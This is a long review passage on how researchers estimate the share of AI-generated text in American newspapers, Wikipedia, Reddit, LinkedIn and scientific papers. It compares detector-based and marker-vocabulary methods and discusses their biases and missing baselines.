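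Estimates of the AI-generated share of written web pages are far below 90%. For 2026, they are 10% of all existing English pages and 24% of existing longer pages in all languages. Even among new English articles, the share is about half. The closest figure is 74% of new pages, from a 2025 study by the marketing software company Ahrefs that He and Govindan cite, but it includes every page with some AI content. A 90% share of all existing pages was never likely by 2026, because even if AI had written every page since ChatGPT's release, nine-tenths of the pages on the web would have had to be less than four years old.

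## Newspapers, Wikipedia and social platforms

Surveys of the whole web cannot show how common AI text is in a particular kind of publication. Visokay and colleagues, for example, place national news outlets in the same tiers as universities and government bodies, and their archive omits much of social media. Researchers studying news, encyclopedias or social platforms have had to build their own collections of text, the most detailed of which covers American newspapers.

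### American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working news feed, which may not be typical of the rest. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site. The commercial detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked AI-written and others human. The combined 9.1% is a flow share, or a share of newly published articles.

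The rate was highest for weather (27.7%), followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). It was lower for crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%). Weather reports are easy to automate, but they make up less than 1% of the collection. Weather, science and health together account for only about 0.8 of the 9.1 percentage points, so most of the flagged articles are on other topics.

Pangram flagged over 15% of articles at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media for AI use, but under 1% at Hearst. Some owners seem to use AI for one task. At Advance Publications, the rate was 81% for weather articles, and the company discloses this use. Boone's papers had high rates across many subjects, including 68% for science and technology. Rates also differed by language, at 8.0% for articles in English and 31.0% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

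Small newspapers had a much higher rate of AI text than large ones overall, but a minority of small papers accounts for much of the AI use. Papers with a print circulation below 100,000 had AI text in 8.5% of their articles on average, but the median paper had it in 2.9%. The 24 larger papers had a median of 1.8%, and a rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme papers, found no significant difference between the groups. A typical small paper may therefore not differ much from a typical large one.

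Russell and colleagues also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The share flagged by the detector rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In summer 2025, it was 4.6% for opinion pieces and 0.7% for news articles in the same three papers. Regular columnists were almost never flagged. Most flagged authors were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates.

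A year later, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reported on 310 guest columns from the same papers. Pangram rated 10 of them as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, together 16% of the columns. This figure excludes staff columnists, so comparing it with the earlier 4.6% would exaggerate any increase.

The manual check of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, found very little disclosure of AI use. It also found that 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI and that two of the others prohibited AI-generated content.

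### How the newspaper audit tested its detector

Two of the audit's authors, Max Spero and Bradley Emi, founded Pangram Labs, as Columbia Journalism Review notes. Checks that do not rely on the company's own accuracy figures are therefore the most useful.

In one check, GPTZero, a competing detector, flagged 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 10 of 500 that Pangram had labelled human. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag between 6% and 10% of articles, depending on how it handled the mixed ones. Desai and colleagues later compared a newer version of Pangram with the language model Claude Fable 5.2 on 1,000 American news articles from November 2026, and the two agreed on 97.6%. Agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, but it makes a fault specific to Pangram less likely.

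Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is good evidence that it is reliable on national opinion pages, but weaker evidence for local sports results. To check local news, the team collected 20,132 old and new articles by ten reporters who each had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before ChatGPT but 40% of those from 2025, so the reporters' natural style is unlikely to explain the flags.

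A fact-check also supports the labels. The researchers found false or fabricated claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human. Such a large gap would be very unlikely if the labels were arbitrary, but it does not show how often the labels are wrong.

Machine translation could have explained the high rate in other languages. To test this, the team had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages. In the Spanish translations, Pangram flagged only 4 of the 100 articles it had labelled human in English, and no longer flagged 32 of the 200 it had flagged in English. At least with this translator, translation hid AI use more often than it caused false alarms.

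None of these checks measures how much AI text Pangram misses in newspapers. Since false positives seem rare, the 9.1% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Counts of AI-run news sites

One title in the collection, Argonaut, turned out to be an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters. A count of AI-run news sites would include Argonaut but not a local paper that uses AI in 5% of its articles. The count has no denominator, so it cannot show what share of news is AI-generated. It can also rise because people search harder for these sites, or because one owner registers more web addresses.

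The newspaper audit shows how much the two measures can differ. Argonaut had about 26 visits, with at most 50 articles per visit, so it can have supplied no more than about 1,300 (8%) of the 17,059 flagged articles. Converting a count of sites into a share of news would require the number of articles on each site and the total for all news outlets. An attention-weighted share would also require readership figures.

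### News outside the United States

Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions To Evidence*, trained a classifier on Turkish news articles from 2021 and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. It flagged about 2.5% of more than 3,500 articles that three major outlets published between 2023 and 2026. The classifier's errors are too large for this figure to show whether Turkish newspapers use less AI than American ones.

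On the test set, the classifier scored 97.08% on F1, which combines sensitivity with the proportion of flags that are correct. Ozdemir reports similar results for human and AI articles, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 3% of articles even if nobody had used AI, and it flagged only 2.5%. The flag rate also stayed much the same across the years, which fits steady false positives better than growing use of AI. Some Turkish journalists probably do use AI to rewrite articles, but the 2.5% figure is not evidence of how many.

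### Wikipedia

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran GPTZero and Binoculars on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles of at least 100 words created in August 2024. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 3.3%. Subtracting the expected false positives from GPTZero's result gave 4.4%, which they present as a lower bound because they could not estimate how many AI articles the detectors missed.

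GPTZero flagged 156 articles and Binoculars flagged 96, including 45 that both flagged. If the detectors err independently, the two-detector equations used for the web survey give a rough estimate of nearly 7% for the AI-generated share, with sensitivities of about 65% for GPTZero and 35% for Binoculars. Detectors tend to miss the same texts, so the true share may have been higher.

Brooks and colleagues inspected the 45 articles and found that eight advertised a business or other organisation and eight pushed a political viewpoint. A few prolific editors can also shift the total. On Italian Wikipedia, one contributor's translations from French accounted for 57 of the articles that Binoculars flagged, nearly 2% of the whole Italian sample.

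More recent figures for the English edition come from Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new editors, mostly university students. Wiki Education brings in about 19% of the edition's new active editors, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles that Wiki Education checked (5.8%), and more than two-thirds of the flagged articles cited real sources that did not support the text.

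Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a July update, tracks the share of student-added text that Pangram flags as AI-generated. The share was near zero before ChatGPT, peaked in spring 2025, and fell to just above 10% after staff began warning students and removing flagged text from articles. Students may have used AI less, or some may have learned to disguise it. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess what Pangram misses. Most of the flags are on drafts and exercises, not published articles. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned chatbot text, except for translation and minor copyediting, which gives all editors more reason to hide their AI use.

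Researchers could count one kind of AI use on Korean Wikipedia without a detector, because edits made with a tool called WikiVault are tagged. A local editor built the tool, which uses a language model to translate English articles and draft new ones. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, but their tagged contributions made up 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content. The share of content is higher because these articles tend to be long. Both figures are lower bounds on AI involvement, since edits made with ordinary chatbots aren't tagged. Editors can also revise the tool's output before publishing it, so the figures don't measure fully AI-generated text.

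Automated articles on Wikipedia also predate language models. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that over half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions were automatically generated. In an audit of 889 articles across many languages, *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) attributed 13.3% to bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. The share was 41.5% in Swahili and 13% in Vietnamese. The two Vietnamese figures probably differ so much because the audit covered a chosen set of concepts, not the whole edition. Anyone estimating an AI-generated share for these editions has to decide whether to count articles that a simple program filled in from a database.

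### Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 large Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of the predictability test DetectGPT. To limit false positives, they analysed only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments. They classified a text as AI-generated only if the detector gave a probability of 99% or more.

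Few comments met this standard. The monthly share peaked at 7.7% in a men's fashion community and 6.3% in r/askscience, both in July 2023, and never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics. The 8.5% peak in r/teenagers is doubtful. The detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT's release, and many were repetitive and lacked punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suggest that older text generators produced them. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so a detector of this type could also flag spam that people typed or pasted.

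Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 95% doubles the estimated share, so the differences between communities are more informative than the shares themselves. Brooks and colleagues also found little AI text in Reddit's political discussions. Of 3,000 comments from 2024 with at least 100 words, fewer than 1% had a GPTZero score above 0.5.

La Cava and colleagues compared the vote scores of AI and human comments in 102 combinations of community and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of these, and AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. One of the largest differences was in a relationship advice community, where a randomly chosen AI comment was about 28 percentage points more likely to score higher than a randomly chosen human comment than to score lower. AI comments were longer, and the comparison did not account for length, topic or the author's popularity, so it does not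 show that readers prefer AI writing.

### LinkedIn and other platforms

AI text appears to be much more common on LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with the open detector EditLens. It put 23.2% of them in its highest class, AI-generated, compared with 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT. If 6.6% is still the false-positive rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a share of at least 17.8%, and more if EditLens misses any AI-generated posts.

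Estimating the share with any AI editing would be much harder, because EditLens classified only 41.9% of the older posts as fully human. The sample also probably favours popular posts, since it includes posts that other sampled authors had commented on or reacted to. The median post had 76 reactions and comments.

Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that a rise of 0.1 in the AI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Ten features, mainly greater length and fewer links, accounted for 92% of this association. Authors may also be more likely to use AI on posts they especially want to succeed.

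A July 2026 report, Pangram's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, covers five platforms. The data come from a browser extension, launched in April, that scans posts as its users scroll, as PPC Land describes. The Decoder reproduces the shares that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated from April to June:

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
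| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These figures cover what the extension's users saw, so they are closer to an attention-weighted share than figures from a random sample of posts would be. But people who install an AI detector are probably not typical readers and may follow different accounts.

### Short posts, closed platforms and automated accounts

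Detection relies on many word choices, and a ten-word reply contains very few. All the social media studies therefore set a minimum length, and their results do not cover shorter posts. On Reddit, the 250-token minimum removed about three-quarters of the comments. If r/askscience had the same mix of lengths and its shorter comments contained no AI text, its peak AI share would fall from 6.3% to about 1.5% of all comments.

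A minimum length can also bias the sample towards AI. On LinkedIn, authors' posts tended to be longer when they had higher AI scores. If someone has a model expand a 30-word note to 80 words, the post enters a sample that would have excluded the original. In the table, AI text appears more common in longer posts on four of the five platforms, so applying the rate for long posts to a whole platform would probably overstate its AI share.

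Researchers also depend on the data they can get from each platform. La Cava and colleagues used archived copies of Reddit, Wu and colleagues used a commercial database of LinkedIn activity, and Pangram used data from its customers' browsing. None of these is a random sample of what people post, and researchers mostly cannot access private groups and messages.

Automated accounts make it unclear what the total should include. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments in a few months. Samples of published comments exclude blocked ones, so better filtering could lower the measured share even if people and programs produced as much AI text as before. Identifying automated accounts would not solve this, because bots can copy human writing and people can post chatbot answers.

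## Scientific papers: estimates from changes in vocabulary

Scientific papers are easier to study than social media posts. Most are long and carry a date, and public archives hold millions from before ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore compare scientists' current writing with their earlier writing and estimate the AI-generated share from the difference, without classifying individual papers. Estimates for 2025 still vary widely, from 11% of the articles in one medical journal in March to 89% of biomedical papers in December.

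### From word counts to a share

Most of these estimates rely on marker words, the ordinary style words such as "delve" or "underscore" that models use more often than people did before 2023. Let *q* be the fraction of papers that contain a particular marker word. Let *p*<sub>human</sub> be the fraction that would contain it if nobody used a model, and *p*<sub>LLM</sub> the fraction that contain it among papers written with a large language model's help. If β is the share of papers written with such help, then

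*q* = (1 − β)*p*<sub>human</sub> + β*p*<sub>LLM</sub>,

and therefore

β = (*q* − *p*<sub>human</sub>) / (*p*<sub>LLM</sub> − *p*<sub>human</sub>).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction in another form. The marker word acts as a crude detector that flags every paper containing it, with *p*<sub>LLM</sub> as its sensitivity and *p*<sub>human</sub> as its false-positive rate. Researchers can count *q* almost exactly, but they have to estimate *p*<sub>LLM</sub> and *p*<sub>human</sub>.

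A lower bound, or floor, needs only *p*<sub>human</sub>. Because *p*<sub>LLM</sub> cannot exceed 1,

β ≥ (*q* − *p*<sub>human</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>human</sub>) ≥ *q* − *p*<sub>human</sub>.

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) illustrates the method with the word "these". In December 2025, 50% of the biomedical abstracts in the study contained the word, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The gap implies that at least 17% of the abstracts were written with LLM assistance. Dividing it by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a tighter lower bound of 25%.

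The tighter bound is easier to understand by counting the abstracts without the word "these". The trend predicted that 67% of abstracts would lack it, but only 50% did, which is a quarter fewer. Even if models had put "these" into every abstract they wrote or edited, they would have had to work on a quarter of all abstracts to produce that drop. If they use the word less consistently, the true share is higher.

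### Samples, floors and estimates

One way to find *p*<sub>LLM</sub> is to have a model produce samples. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied this approach to 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024, after an earlier study of peer reviews. The method needs two word distributions, *P* from human sentences and *Q* from model-written ones. It treats each observed sentence *x*<sub>i</sub> as a draw from a mixture of the two, and finds the fraction α that makes the whole collection most probable by maximising

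Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + α*Q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)].

In *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US research grants, researchers obtained *Q* by having GPT-3.5 rewrite human-written abstracts, using prompts adapted from Liang and colleagues. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* that the method's error was below 3.5% in earlier tests.

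Liang and colleagues estimated that α in September 2024 was 23% for abstracts of computer science preprints and 9% for abstracts in the Nature family of journals. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the same study as a chapter, reports higher estimates for shorter papers, crowded research areas and first authors who post preprints often. These figures are shares of sentences, but other researchers sometimes quote them as shares of papers. That would be correct only if language models had modified either every sentence of a paper or none.

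The model-written samples are also the method's weak point, because nobody knows which models and instructions scientists use. Suppose a word appears in 20% of papers and would appear in 10% without models. If 60% of model-assisted papers contain the word, then β, the share of papers that are model-assisted, is 20%. If only 30% of them contain it, β is 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues point to a real case in which Liang and colleagues estimated the AI share of computer science abstracts at 18% in early 2024, while Geng and Trotta, using different model-written samples, estimated 35%.

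In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) tried to reduce this dependence by using models from four developers, each with two sets of instructions. They searched for the mixture of human and model styles that best reproduced the word frequencies in real abstracts. The share resembling GPT-3.5 rose and later fell, presumably as people moved to newer models. The overall estimate still varied with the words chosen for the analysis.

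In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) estimated AI use without model-written samples. They adapted the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, they projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the actual frequency exceeded the projection. "Delves" was 28 times as common as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points above its projection, which by itself gives a lower bound of 4.5% for the share of abstracts written with AI help.

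Vocabulary also changes for reasons other than AI, but the kind of word that becomes more common helps to distinguish the causes. During the Covid pandemic, the excess words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they were almost all style words, two-thirds of them verbs, and their use rose in many fields at once.

Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a list gives a higher lower bound on the share written with LLM help than counting a single word, because an abstract that lacks "potential" may contain "crucial". A list of 222 rare words gave a lower bound of 11.1%, and a separate list of ten common words gave 11.0%. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), used later data and reported a lower bound of 13.5% for 2024, and up to 40% for some groups of papers.

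Researchers have since used similar methods in other fields. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, estimated that models had influenced 15.3% of civil engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. In their final step, they compare each year with 2022 rather than with a projected trend. Many of the marker words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so part of each estimate probably reflects ordinary changes in vocabulary.

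Holzwarth and colleagues turn the floor into an estimate. They start from 379 marker words and count the papers that contain at least one word from a chosen list. As the list grows, nearly every model-assisted paper eventually contains a listed word, so *p*<sub>LLM</sub> is close to 1 and the floor is close to the true share. If the list grows too long, nearly every human paper contains one as well, and the difference is too small to measure. They therefore discard any list with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and choose the one with the highest floor from the rest.

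In simulations, this procedure recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulations used the correct human word frequencies, so they tested the choice of word list and the arithmetic but not the trend line.

### Biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers with full text. They estimated that authors had used a model for at least some of the text in 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The estimate for December 2025 alone was 89%, meaning that papers with no word from the chosen list were about a ninth as common as expected from the earlier trend.

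A long section gives authors more opportunities to use a model, so the researchers also analysed random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

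Researchers seem to use models most for interpretation and summary, and least for describing procedures. As the last row shows, the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts papers or passages. Signs of AI use appear in 89% of papers but in only 40% of random passages from them. The 40% figure may be somewhat low, because a model can edit a 255-word passage without leaving any marker word in it.

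Differences between countries are just as large. For 2025, the estimates were 85% for papers from South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. Countries where most people speak English natively had a combined share of 37%, compared with 72% for all others. Translation and language editing are obvious reasons for the gap. Kobak and colleagues suggest another: native speakers may use models equally often but notice and remove the unnatural words.

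The British figure is also sensitive to small errors in the predicted trend. In 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, 91% of British papers already contained a word from the list used for this comparison. By 2025 the figure was 95%. The 28% estimate implies that the trend predicted about 93%. If the correct prediction were one point higher, the estimate would fall to 16%; if it were one point lower, the estimate would rise to 37%. South Korean papers started from 72%, which leaves far more room to measure a change.

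### Astronomy papers and the effect of length

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted how often 38 marker words appear in the main text of 207,111 astronomy papers from January 2015 to June 2026, rather than just whether they appear. Without help from a language model, a paper's expected count would be its length multiplied by a background rate, which can differ by subject and change over time. Help from a language model multiplies that count by a factor they call the excess.

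The word counts alone cannot reveal both the excess and the share of papers that have it. Let *M* be the marker rate across all papers divided by the background rate, and *E* the same ratio for model-assisted papers. Ignoring differences between subjects, the share is roughly

(*M* − 1) / (*E* − 1).

If *M* is 1.4, the share is 80% when *E* is 1.5 but 20% when *E* is 3, because many lightly marked papers can produce the same total as a few heavily marked ones.

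Saad and Ting measured how model-assisted astronomy prose differs from the background using 392 papers whose authors said they had used a model. They searched for these statements with a program that excluded mentions of the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude, then read each one it found. This method replaces Liang and colleagues' artificial samples with real use, but it assumes that marker words are equally common in declared and undeclared model-assisted papers. The 2025 estimate would rise by 22 percentage points if declared papers had twice as many markers as undeclared ones, and fall by 4 points if they had half as many.

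Saad and Ting's main estimate is that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 show traces of a language model, with a 95% interval from 46% to 62%. Their estimates are 20% for 2024 and 87% for the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure also has a systematic error of up to 26 points upwards, because it depends on the background rate, meaning how common marker words would have been without models. These words were already becoming more common before 2020, and the main estimate assumes that rise continued. If the background rate is instead held at its 2020 level, all later growth counts as model use and the estimate is about 80%. A third version, which bases the background rate on the drift of neutral words, gives a figure in between. None of the variants they tried gave less than 36%.

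Saad and Ting also ran Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator on the astronomy papers. For 2025, it gave 47% with the marker words and 51% with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect models to overuse. Saad and Ting attribute this to the papers' length. The median main text grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. An author who uses a word once per 5,000 words, on average, has a 59% chance of including it in the shorter paper and a 72% chance in the longer one. A trend line fitted to earlier years evidently corrects for only part of this growth.

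The method may do worse in this test than on biomedical papers. Nearly every astronomy paper probably contains at least one of the ten neutral words, so the result would depend on the few papers that contain none, and Holzwarth and colleagues discard word lists that make the estimate too unstable. Biomedical papers may also have lengthened at a steadier rate. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust estimates from whole papers of varying length.

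Holzwarth and colleagues' random passages mostly avoid this problem because nearly all are the same length. If 68% of passages from discussion sections show signs of a model, at least 68% of papers must also show them. For biomedical papers in December 2025, about two-thirds is therefore a safer minimum than 89%, although it still relies on a trend line.

### How many authors disclose

Only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers contain a statement of AI use, about one for every 66 papers with a trace. The search program probably missed few statements, since a check of 150 undeclared papers found none. Nearly all the statements mention grammar, clarity or language editing, which many journals already allow. Saad and Ting think authors don't disclose AI use because they want to avoid stigma, not hide misconduct.

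Some other samples have even lower disclosure rates. Only 15 of the 7,251 JAMA Network Open articles in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* disclosed a model's help with writing, although the sample starts almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the 195 articles that the detector flagged, 6 included a disclosure. In *ChatGPT "contamination"*, Gray (2024) took more than a million articles containing possible marker words and searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI". Only 767 matched, and many of those were about AI tools. Gray estimated that models had helped with at least 60,000 papers in 2023, just over 1% of all articles, which is low compared with later estimates.

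### A trace somewhere or an AI-generated label

JAMA Network Open had a flag rate of 11.2% in March 2025, far below the estimates for biomedicine as a whole, but the figures count different things. The detector flags an article when over 10% of its text is probably AI-generated. Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if a model edited any part of it heavily enough to leave a marker word. An article with one polished paragraph could easily meet their definition but fall below the detector's threshold.

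The detector caught 40% of the articles that disclosed AI use. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1%, the Rogan-Gladen correction converts the flagged share of 11.2% into a rough estimate of 26% for the true share. This estimate is unreliable because the sensitivity was measured on only fifteen articles, and that uncertainty alone allows anything from about 15% to 67%. But an American journal probably publishes many American authors, and the vocabulary estimate for American papers in 2025 was 39%, so the detector and the vocabulary method may not disagree much.

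arXiv is a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In October 2025 it stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI-generated text among them. It gave no figures in its announcement, so Elazar and Antoniak estimated them from computer science abstracts on arXiv. They used Liang and colleagues' vocabulary method, corrected for false positives, and the detector Pangram.

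| Computer science abstracts | Vocabulary, 2023 | Vocabulary, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and position papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods support arXiv's impression that review papers are more often AI-generated. But other papers are so much more numerous that they include almost six times as many AI-generated papers as reviews do. The comparison covers only papers that arXiv accepted, so the rates among submissions may have been higher.

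The vocabulary method gave the higher figures in 2023 and the lower ones in 2025. A likely reason is that it detects the style of early models, which newer models and more careful authors produce less often.

Estimates from full texts can be lower or higher than those from abstracts, depending on whether the method labels the text as a whole or looks for any trace of AI use. Elazar and Antoniak retested 430 computer science papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of the full texts. For 2025, this lowered the estimated share to 26% for review papers and 16% for others. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate rises from 68% for abstracts to 89% for full papers. A longer text has more places for a trace to appear, but it is less likely to be labelled AI-generated as a whole if a model wrote only the abstract.

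The main estimates for scientific papers therefore need their definitions beside them:

| Source | Papers | Period | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | Sentences that a model wrote or changed | 23% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Abstracts with a model's help, as a floor | 13.5% |
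| Sanger and Maurer | Civil engineering abstracts | 2025 | Abstracts with excess marker words compared with 2022 | 26.9% |
| *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* | JAMA Network Open articles | March 2025 | Articles that a detector rates as over 10% AI text | 11.2% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science abstracts, excluding reviews | 2025 | Abstracts that Pangram flags | 23.3% |
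| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers | 2025 | Papers with a trace in the main text | 54%, possibly up to 80% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers | December 2025 | Papers with a trace in any main section | 89% |

### The missing baseline

Every vocabulary estimate depends on how people would write today if language models did not exist, which nobody can observe. Some scientists still write without a model, but researchers cannot tell which papers are theirs, and these scientists may have picked up vocabulary from reading model-written text.

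Researchers can at least test their projections on years before ChatGPT, when the excess should be close to zero. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this with 398,296 abstracts, projecting word frequencies for those years from still earlier ones. The excess was at most 2.2 percentage points for single words and 2.9 for lists of words. By 2026 the corresponding floors were 16.1% and 33.0%, so ordinary changes in vocabulary are unlikely to account for more than a small part of them.

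Changes in subject matter may account for more of the 33.0% floor. It fell to 14.7% when Lee kept only words that three language models all classified as style. But comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar older one from the same journal left the floor almost unchanged, at 34.1%.

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72.1% for the same Korean abstracts, more than twice the lower bound from word lists. Lee also had five models write 1,437 abstracts under various instructions. If authors have models draft their abstracts as Lee did, the 2026 share would be between 77% and 97%. The light polishing that Lee tested could not have produced the observed vocabulary even if every author had used it. The estimated share therefore depends on an assumption about how people use the models.

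A test on old papers cannot show whether models have changed how people write on their own. Authors who know the marker words may avoid them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", a more common word that had drawn less attention, kept rising. Because the decline started before OpenAI released its next major model in May, Geng and Trotta think that authors were editing the words out.

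Authors can also tell the model to avoid such words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four of them, the words became less common but did not disappear.

Later declines may have more to do with changes in the models. Geng, Dong and Poibeau found that newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". They also found that "together" became rarer in abstracts and then much more common, probably because older models underuse the word and newer ones overuse it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, concludes that a list of marker words soon becomes outdated.

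Most of the words that became more common after 2022 had not faded by 2025. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers. After 2022, the frequency of 796 words rose significantly, while that of 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024. Another 199 became less common, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

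A fixed list of marker words underestimates AI use as those words become less common in AI-assisted text. Saad and Ting therefore let the markers' excess vary over time, and estimate that it fell from 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026. A smaller excess also makes the estimate of AI use more sensitive to errors in the background rate. The 87% estimate for early 2026 is therefore less certain than its interval suggests, and it depends heavily on the declared papers.

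People may also adopt the models' vocabulary, which would push estimates too high. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise in words that models favor, even in unscripted podcast conversations. If authors who use no model now put "these" in 40% of their abstracts instead of the predicted 33%, the minimum share estimated from that word would fall from 25% to 17%.

Holzwarth and colleagues argue that changes in human habits have a smaller and slower effect than having a model edit a text. The speed of the rise and its concentration in particular papers support this. In 2026, Korean abstracts that contained the new formal vocabulary were less likely to contain a common plain verb that it seems to be replacing (7.3% against 12.7%). Lee notes that an author who had adopted the whole style could produce the same pattern, but that the pattern would be less likely if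 words were spreading separately from person to person.

The mix of authors can also change. Before 2023, papers from countries where English is not the main language contained fewer marker words. If these countries contribute a growing share of papers, the expected frequency should fall, and a trend line that misses this will make the estimate too low. Estimating each country separately reduces the problem but leaves fewer papers for each estimate.

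### What surveys of researchers can check

Surveys offer a separate check because they do not depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues collected the results of ten surveys. In one from summer 2023, 22% of 2,165 biomedical authors reported using a language model to write or edit manuscripts, close to the estimate of 19% of papers for that year. In another, conducted between November 2023 and April 2024, 43% of 816 researchers said they used one for writing, compared with an estimated 52% of papers in 2024.

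Surveys from about the same period can disagree. In a survey by the journal Nature between March and May 2024, only 28% of 5,229 researchers said they had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft, well below the estimate of 52% of papers for that year. In a survey by the publisher Wiley in the summer of 2025, over 70% of respondents said they used models for writing assistance such as copyediting and translation. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this in good agreement with their own estimate of 77% of papers for 2025. AI use probably grew between the two surveys, but Wiley's question also covered more kinds of help.

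Surveys also count people, while the vocabulary methods count papers. If each of a paper's five authors had an independent 28% chance of running some of the text through a model, 81% of papers would contain model-edited text. Co-authors do not decide independently, and often one of them does most of the writing, so the real figure would be lower. A researcher who used a model for one paper in six would count as a user in a survey. Some respondents may not admit to using a model.

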